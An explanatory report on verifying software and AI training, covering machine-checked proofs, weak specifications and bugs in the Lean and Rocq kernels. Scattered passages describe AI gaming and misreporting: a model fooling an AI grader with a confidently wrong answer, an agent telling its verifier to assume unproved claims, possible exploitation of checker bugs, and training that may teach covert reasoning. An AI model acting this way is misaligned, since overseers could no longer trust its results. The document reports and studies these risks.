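Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. If a misrouted request were ten percentage points less likely to get a right answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by only 0.08 points. If the model normally got half the questions right, a test would need about 1.6 million questions for that drop to equal two standard errors. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 4,000 questions would have been enough, but only if the test requests went through the same routing as users' requests.

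Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints were frequent enough to prompt an investigation. Diagnosis was difficult because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the other two changes and switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

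### Errors in grading

Bugs in training code can also damage the evidence developers use to judge whether a model is safe. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward depends on that reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it does next. Anthropic therefore generally avoids rewarding or penalising the chain of thought.

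Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much it had changed the models' reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had affected their ability to reason covertly or keep secrets.

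Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praises Anthropic for the disclosure but argues that a few hours of checking should have exposed the bug in the earlier models. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all episodes included the chain of thought, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about one in 4,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 had affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would almost certainly have missed it. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes. Developers can automate this test and run it on far more episodes.

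Reward code can also work as its programmers intended and still accept bad work. Anthropic screens training tasks for such weaknesses and monitors training for models that exploit them, though it acknowledges that the screening did not catch every faulty task in time. When Anthropic tested a key part of the monitoring on known exploits, about 90% of them triggered a severe warning. The exploits that the monitor did not reliably detect included one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

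### Bugs in the software around an agent

An agent also depends on ordinary software that passes messages and carries out its actions. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported in September 2026 that he had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the model restated the toolkit's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, and how a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes. These fixed bugs including race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of simultaneous events, as in the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler.

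Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and explain that formalising code is a good way to find them, because it forces people and models to state their assumptions, such as whether a request for memory can fail. But they add that an AI model's restatement of a program may differ from the program, so finding 16 sets of fixes this way does not show that the repaired toolkit is correct.

### When the code does what it should

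Even training code with no bugs can produce behaviour that its developers did not want. In the same 2019 project as the sign error, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, again using people's choices as the reward. The resulting models copied 98% of their sentences straight from the source when summarising news articles, and 71% when summarising Reddit posts.

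The labelers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. The researchers disagreed with the labelers, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that they found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Correcting the sign of the reward had stopped the obscene text, but no code fix would have stopped the copying, because it came from the labelers' ratings.

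## Programs with machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input to a program, so engineers sometimes use proofs when testing cannot give them enough confidence. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed the standard method in the late 1960s. The programmer attaches mathematical statements to certain points in a program, then shows that each statement is true whenever the computer reaches that point.

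### How a proof covers every input

The following program divides one whole number, a, by another, b:

1. Set q to 0 and r to a.
2. As long as r is at least b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.
3. Return q as the quotient and r as the remainder.

For 17 and 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and the program returns 3 with a remainder of 2.

The specification has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume about its inputs, here that a ≥ 0 and b > 0. The postcondition is what must be true at the end, here that a = qb + r and 0 ≤ r < b. To get from one to the other, the programmer needs an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. For this loop, the invariant is that a = qb + r and r ≥ 0. The proof has four steps:

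1. Before the first pass, q is 0 and r is a, so qb + r equals a. The precondition ensures that r ≥ 0.
2. Each pass changes qb + r into (q + 1)b + (r − b), which is the same number. The new r is not negative, because the program subtracts b only when r is at least b.
3. The loop ends only when r < b. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
4. The loop must end, because b is at least 1, so r gets smaller on every pass and can never fall below 0.

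These steps cover infinitely many cases, but not b = 0, which the precondition excludes. If b were 0, the program would keep subtracting 0 forever. Anyone who reuses the program must therefore make sure b is positive. The Ariane 5 engineers reused a routine with an unwritten precondition of this kind, a limit on horizontal velocity, and the new rocket exceeded it.

Finding the invariant usually takes the most thought. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer often has to write the invariants, while an automatic solver handles much of the remaining logic. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned the logic this requires and describes a tool that uses language models to add the missing statements.

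For larger programs, engineers often prove refinement, which means that the specification allows everything the code can do. For example, a specification might let an operating system run any task that is ready, while the code always runs the first task in a list. The engineers first define when a state of the code matches a state of the specification, perhaps when the list contains exactly the ready tasks. They then show that whenever the code takes a step from a matching state, the specification allows a step after which the two still match. If the two also match at the start, they match after every step.

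Refinement proofs can be chained. If the machine code refines the C code and the C code refines the specification, the machine code refines the specification.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known program with a machine-checked proof is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the memory and the processor. Researchers in Sydney finished the proof in 2009. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) describes it as running from an abstract specification down to the C code.

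According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C. It left out the boot code, which starts the machine, and 600 lines of assembly, which programmers write as individual machine instructions. The proof took up 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 for each line of C it covered. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification work at about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,700 person-years.

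The researchers proved much more than the absence of crashes, because the specification describes how the kernel must respond in every situation. According to the seL4 project, the proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows and memory leaks. In their slides, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) advertised "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to "conditions apply". The conditions were that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were all correct.

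Later work shortened this list. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. It also reports proofs that the kernel enforces its rules on access and on the flow of information between programs. Trustworthy Systems still list the assembly code among their assumptions, and warn that users may expect something of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

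CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, removes the need to trust a compiler in a different way, by proving the compiler itself correct. Its main theorem is that if CompCert translates a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the compiled program behaves only in ways the original allows. Bugs in the original remain, but the proved part of the compiler adds no new ones. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. According to Dafny, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

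Early versions of CompCert had unproved parts, including the front end, which reads the C program and works out the type of each value. The theorem also assumed that Leroy's formal descriptions of C and the processor were right.

### Where outsiders found bugs

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

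CompCert's first bugs were in its unproved front end. One program compared −1 with the result of a logical test. That result is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller. CompCert treated both as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, and gave the opposite answer. The researchers found five similar bugs in the front end, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions contain a number that must fit in 16 bits, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that was too large. The assembler, a separate program that encodes the instructions, caught the error.

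Csmith found no mistranslations in the proved part of CompCert. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking, and by early 2011 the latest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they had found no mistranslations. The other compilers all had bugs in their optimisers, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's optimiser was one of the parts Leroy had proved.

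In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each must keep data consistent across several computers even if messages go missing or machines fail. By testing the systems and reading their code, the researchers found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
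|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, files and users | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proved protocols that keep the computers consistent | 0 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. But the researchers looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are hard to get right, and found none. Most of the bugs were where proved and unproved code met. The researchers wrote testing tools for those places that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

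The word "verified" means little without a statement of what was proved, because the proof may cover only a small part of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but says that the label "formally verified" does not give him confidence in a system, because people use it for many different things. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen replied a week later with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

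The compression library lean-zip is a recent example from AI-written code. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how a programmer then fuzzed the library and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The theorem was still true because it concerned the Lean program, not the runtime.

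A round-trip theorem is also a weak specification by itself. Two routines that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem covers only data that the library has compressed, but a decompressor may receive a file that is damaged or that an attacker has built.

### The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem

Proofs written by people were too expensive for most software, as the figures for seL4 suggest. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published a much larger set written by Claude, covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

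Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system works:

1. It starts from a fuzz harness, a short program that the library's developers wrote for Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The harness takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions.
2. A compiler turns the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that make the program crash whenever it uses memory wrongly or does something the C language leaves undefined.
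3. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude tries to prove that.

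The theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. It also covers every response from Linux and every arrangement of memory that the models allow. Developers don't need to learn any logic to use the system, because nobody writes the specification by hand.

An agent could cheat at the repair step, since a library that does nothing will never crash. So Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the code, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged and audited every change.

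Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. This comparison overstates the achievement, because machine code has many more steps than C, and a shorter proof of the same theorem is usually better. A typical program had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

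Failed proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs in libraries that developers had already fuzzed. Anthropic reports that some had gone undetected for years. Lim and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try because it works best with small inputs that run quickly. Another bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

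The trusted base has three parts: the harness and the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq checker with the computer it runs on. The proof is about the compiled machine code, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base. If the compiler had introduced a crash, the proof would have failed.

Claude also proved some stronger properties. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

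### What "no crash" leaves out

A proof that a program always ends normally rules out memory errors, which attackers often use to take over computers. It also rules out endless loops. It does not rule out wrong answers unless the harness checks for them. Some harnesses do, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

A proof that a program never crashes would probably not have revealed the forged-signature bug in wolfSSL or most of the silent faults that Wen and colleagues found in AI training code.

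The theorem also covers only the way the harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library for opening, reading and closing data streams. Its reading function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but a bug makes it compare each request with the stream's total size. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the first read is harmless, but the second should return only the last 24 bytes. Because 40 is less than 64, the function copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes beyond the end.

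The harness in this example opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. Claude could correctly prove that the harness never crashes, but the library would still be dangerous to any program that reads twice. A proof covering every legal sequence of calls would need an invariant, for example that the current position never passes the end of the stream. The second read would break this invariant, so attempting the proof would reveal the bug.

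To see how much this matters, Lim and colleagues counted the functions that real harnesses use. For 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs, they also had AI agents write broader harnesses, which can make legal calls in any order. The table gives the average and four examples.

| Library | Functions in the original harness | Functions in the broader harness |
|---|---|---|
| CGIF | 100% | 100% |
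| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| pupnp | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| Average of 29 libraries | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These percentages measure safety only indirectly, because a single function that reads files from strangers may matter more than dozens that only the programmer's own code calls, and developers tend to write harnesses for the risky ones. But even CGIF's harness may call every function in only one fixed order. Lim and colleagues report finding new bugs when they tested libraries with the broader harnesses. They published these harnesses as a challenge to others, because the proofs will be much harder. An agent can follow a fixed sequence of calls step by step, but to cover sequences of any length it has to find the right invariants.

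According to OpenNET, the model of the computer also leaves out programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time), libraries loaded while a program is running, and hardware faults. The race conditions in the Therac-25 would fall outside such a model. So would most of the software that trains and serves large AI models, because it runs on many processors at once.

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V processors, and other processors need different machine code. Many of the proved properties probably hold for that code too, since the source code is the same, but the theorem does not cover it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Leip describes x86 instructions as notably harder to model than RISC-V instructions.

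In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went beyond crashes and used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, on the type of processor found in most phones. One is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot use them to read yesterday's messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof on their own.

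### Proofs that nobody reads

Long before these projects, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs would never earn the trust that people place in mathematics. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as they read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work, not simply because a proof has been written down. Many published proofs are wrong, and mathematicians find the errors through this process.

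De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would get no such scrutiny because they are long and dull. They also argued that no proof can cover the step from what people want to a formal specification, because that step is informal, and that real programs change so often that a proof would soon be out of date.

They were right that nobody would read the proofs. Trustworthy Systems compare the printed seL4 proof to a stack of paper half a metre high, and at that rate the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem would make one 450 metres high. The usual reply is that nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

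CompCert supports this reply. Few people can have read all 42,000 lines, yet six years of processor time spent on testing found no mistranslations in the part those lines covered, while compilers that many more people had read and used had hundreds of bugs. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, which also supports the reply. Checking every step mechanically seems to be at least as good as a community of readers at finding errors in the steps.

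The objection is much stronger when applied to the specifications, which state what is to be proved. Fonseca and colleagues found three bugs in specifications, which a proof checker could not catch. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with AI-written proofs. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers need to carry out certain tests before relying on such code. In many cases nobody had yet carried them out systematically.

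But people can read a theorem even when they can't read its proof. Lim and colleagues read the theorems within weeks of the work by Anthropic and Theorem, and the gap they found was visible in the harnesses, which are short. De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never receive this kind of scrutiny. It depends on the proofs being published, and Lim and colleagues found public proofs for only 32 of the 123 libraries. The proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those lines in 130 hours, whereas reading the full proof would take about 16 years of full-time work.

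The objection about changing programs has weakened as well. When people wrote the proofs, a change to the code could mean weeks of repairs. Now, after a change, the system that Anthropic and Theorem built generates a new theorem automatically, and an agent can attempt a new proof. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes much of the new interest in verification to AI coding agents, which make proofs easier to produce and write programs that people understand less well. Generating proofs still takes substantial computation, which Lim and colleagues list among the problems still to solve.

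### Abstract and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can show with certainty how an abstract machine behaves, because its rules define it. But a physical computer obeys cause and effect, he said, which people can learn about only by observation, so no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on one. The article caused an uproar, and ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest its publication.

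Klein explains the idea behind the seL4 proof in *Correct OS kernel?* by writing that "programs are just mathematics in the end", which Fetzer would have rejected. But the two sides are close in practice, because the seL4 researchers always listed correct hardware among their assumptions, which concedes Fetzer's main point. That point mattered for CompCert, whose description of the PowerPC accepted numbers that the real processor could not hold.

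However, most of the gaps that outsiders found were between proved software and other software, such as a front end, a runtime or the code that handles network messages, rather than between mathematics and physics. Engineers can close these gaps with further proofs, as the seL4 researchers did for the compiler.

Engineers can test whether a formal description matches something that nobody has specified. The developers of the proved Python interpreter ran 1.7 million random programs on it and on CPython. The results differed in about 850 cases (0.05%), which OpenNET reports were known edge cases. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, and tested each Lean version against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. Their agents have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the code that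 needs checking. The work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

A machine-checked proof about a program also relies on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. A proof that a kernel keeps its data secret could be valid for a model of the processor that lacks this flaw, while the kernel still leaks data on the real processor.

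Fetzer's argument applies to testing too. A passed test shows what one computer did on one occasion, and anyone who expects other computers to do the same is relying on observation, as he described. His argument rules out certainty, but an engineer may not need certainty. If she is 99% sure that all of a proof's assumptions are true, she can be at least 99% sure of its conclusion. She can then look for mistakes in the assumptions by running the program on a real machine, where the hardware and the unproved code also have to work. Such a test exposed the swapped fields in Philipp's verified SSH program.

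## Errors in specifications and proof checkers

A correct proof gives users little protection if the specification is too weak, as it was for the sorting routine that always returned an empty list. A buggy proof checker may also accept a proof of a false statement. Both problems are more urgent now because AI models write specifications and proofs faster than people can read them, and have become good at finding bugs in checkers.

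### Programs verified against weak specifications

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what a verifier had proved about AI-written programs. They reproduced a 2025 method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny's verifier checks it, and other software translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since surpassed, to generate ten programs for each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%.

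Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that their loops end, for example, but not that their answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a function or predicate in the specification. (A predicate is a condition that is either true or false for given values.)

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification contains a predicate called MaxCorrect, and the program returns 0 for every list.

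| Definition of MaxCorrect | Program's postcondition | Does Dafny accept the program? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | None | Yes, because there is nothing to prove about the result |
| The result is at least 0 | MaxCorrect is true | Yes, because 0 is at least 0 |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | MaxCorrect is true | No, because 0 is the wrong answer for 5, 3, 7 |

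A simple automatic check for references to the specification would reject the program in the first row, but not the one in the second.

The 1.9% figure does not measure how many programs had a meaningful specification, and Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. For example, the postcondition "the result equals 2x" completely describes the result of a program that doubles a number x, but it would fail the check because it does not refer to a separate predicate. A postcondition that does refer to one would pass even if that predicate is always true.

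The 94.7% is harder to explain away, although the instructions probably account for much of it. The example program in the 2025 prompt had no postcondition, and the model followed its pattern. The example contained some expected results, but Dafny assumes these are right during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the 2025 method. That rate was a poor guide to correctness. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed an extended set of tests, so Dafny had accepted at least 355 programs that failed.

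The researchers had found a similar problem in their own system, VCG, where about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted did not refer to the specification. They changed VCG to reject such components, then tried it on two sets of Rust programming problems. On the first set, VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs in 2,080 attempts, and 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the second, it produced 1,545 in 6,870 attempts, and 229 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests.

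The second set came from VeriContest, a benchmark for AI-written code with proofs. VeriContest also tests the specification by turning the postcondition into a program and running it on right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good postcondition accepts 7 and rejects 0. Of the 1,316 VCG programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, 535 (41%) passed all of VeriContest's checks. Many of the others were probably correct programs with a defective specification. A programmer or an AI agent may later rewrite such a program to make it faster, break it, and still be able to prove that it meets the defective specification.

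VCG passed every check in 7.8% of all 6,870 attempts. The best earlier published result was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, but the two systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair their work. Newer models may do much better. Testing a specification cannot reveal a missing requirement that none of the examples involve.

### What "checked in Lean" means

On the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out his tests for AI-written proofs as four questions:

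1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard gives an example of a misstated theorem, a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup> for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles this statement without error, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. No valid proof exists, so anyone who tried to write one would discover the mistake.

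A statement that is too weak gives no such warning. If the statement excluded zero but covered only exponents divisible by 4, a proof that mathematicians have known since the 17th century would compile. A careless reader might then believe that Lean had checked the whole theorem.

An expert can easily read one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic groups from which all finite groups can be built. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic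 groups, which are the groups on the list that fit no general pattern.

He considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because the right one would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof could still exist if a definition were too broad and admitted groups that don't belong, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

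Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper and a Lean file together could easily assume that they matched.

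Compiling the code can be difficult as well. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about it until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled.

The third question matters because a proof may rely on extra axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. An agent could add the theorem itself as an axiom, much as the agent in Philipp's project told its verifier to assume what it could not prove. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so software can detect this trick.

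*The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, reports an audit that applied all four questions to the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved. AI agents carried out this small audit of AI-written work, so they may have missed some errors. But reading uncovered all 13 overstatements, which no kernel could have found.

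### Bugs in Lean and Rocq

One kernel bug can make a proof assistant accept any statement. Suppose the kernel accepts some statement P and also accepts "not P". P implies "P or Q" for any statement Q. Since "not P" rules out P, Q must be true. Q could be the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, or that a program never crashes.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel simplifies some data type definitions before checking them. This removed any parameter that the definition's contents never used, so the kernel did not check what the user had put there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a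 fix one hour later, and Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

The disproof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in Rust. nanoda checked the parameters that Lean ignored, but a different bug made it skip the name of a type in one kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression of that kind in the place that Lean did not check. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

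According to Lean, Patrick Hulin had found a separate kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before, and more reports followed over the next month. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI model to look for mistakes in the kernel. De Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda had caught every mistake Selsam had found by then. Later finds were more mixed, according to Lean's release notes. The table includes the Collatz bug for comparison.

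| Location | What went wrong | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (Collatz bug) | The kernel did not check unused parameters in some definitions | An older copy of nanoda accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| Kernel | A test answered "no" when it should have reported an error | nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| Kernel | The answer to one comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda rejected both false proofs |
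| Runtime | A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt memory | nanoda was unaffected, because it does not use Lean's runtime |
| Arithmetic library | Older versions could give wrong results in rare cases | Checkers that do not use this library would catch the errors |

Like Lean, Rocq, the proof assistant that Anthropic and Theorem had used for their no-crash proofs, had such bugs. In 2026 a search with Claude found seven in its kernel.

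A false proof can also appear valid when the kernel is working correctly. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a nonsensical proof that received the blue ticks Lean displays beside a checked theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, in a routine for extracting part of a text. The company found the fault while trying out a new method of reviewing code with GPT-5.6.

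These bugs cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith. To trigger the Collatz bug, someone had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean people normally use would have rejected it. An AI agent under pressure to produce a proof might do this, just as coding agents have found ways around tests. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Breitner, who works on Lean, still thought the risk serious enough to spend much of his leave on a better checker.

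### Whether every verifier needs another verifier

The bugs of 2026 support the first step of Yampolskiy's argument, that anything that checks a proof may make mistakes and so needs its own checker. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it himself. The comparison is only partly right, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with several different programs, while few people can test an expert's word that way.

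The regress is less serious when each checker is easier to check than the proofs it accepts. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. The kernel does not grow with the proof, so it can check the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem without anyone having to read them. Work on one kernel also benefits every proof it checks. But a small kernel can still have bugs, as Lean's did, and it relies on a compiler, a runtime and other software that may be much larger.

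A second defence is to run several separately written checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that this is worthwhile. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. A proof assistant has to store a complete record of each proof before another program can check it, and these records take up a lot of memory. Isabelle does not need them, because its programming language allows only the kernel's own rules to create a theorem. Paulson also knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that got past a kernel.

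He published this on 30 July, two days before de Moura reported that nanoda had caught Selsam's bugs. People had deliberately looked for those bugs, so they show that a second checker can save someone from a false theorem they believed, but not that one has. nanoda also accepted one false proof in August, and the Collatz disproof got past an older copy, so separately written checkers sometimes fail together, as the students' missile programs did. An agent trying to deceive two checkers can also look for a bug in each and combine them.

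A more direct defence is to prove that a checker is sound. In October, Lean began to include con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof translates everything con-leche accepts into statements about sets, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

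Con-leche's proof adds assurance even though Lean's official kernel checked it. If both kernels accepted the same false theorem, con-leche would have a bug that its proof rules out. The official kernel must then have accepted a false proof about con-leche as well as the false theorem, and an ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause both. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is more plausible, since the proof does not cover them. To guard against that, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

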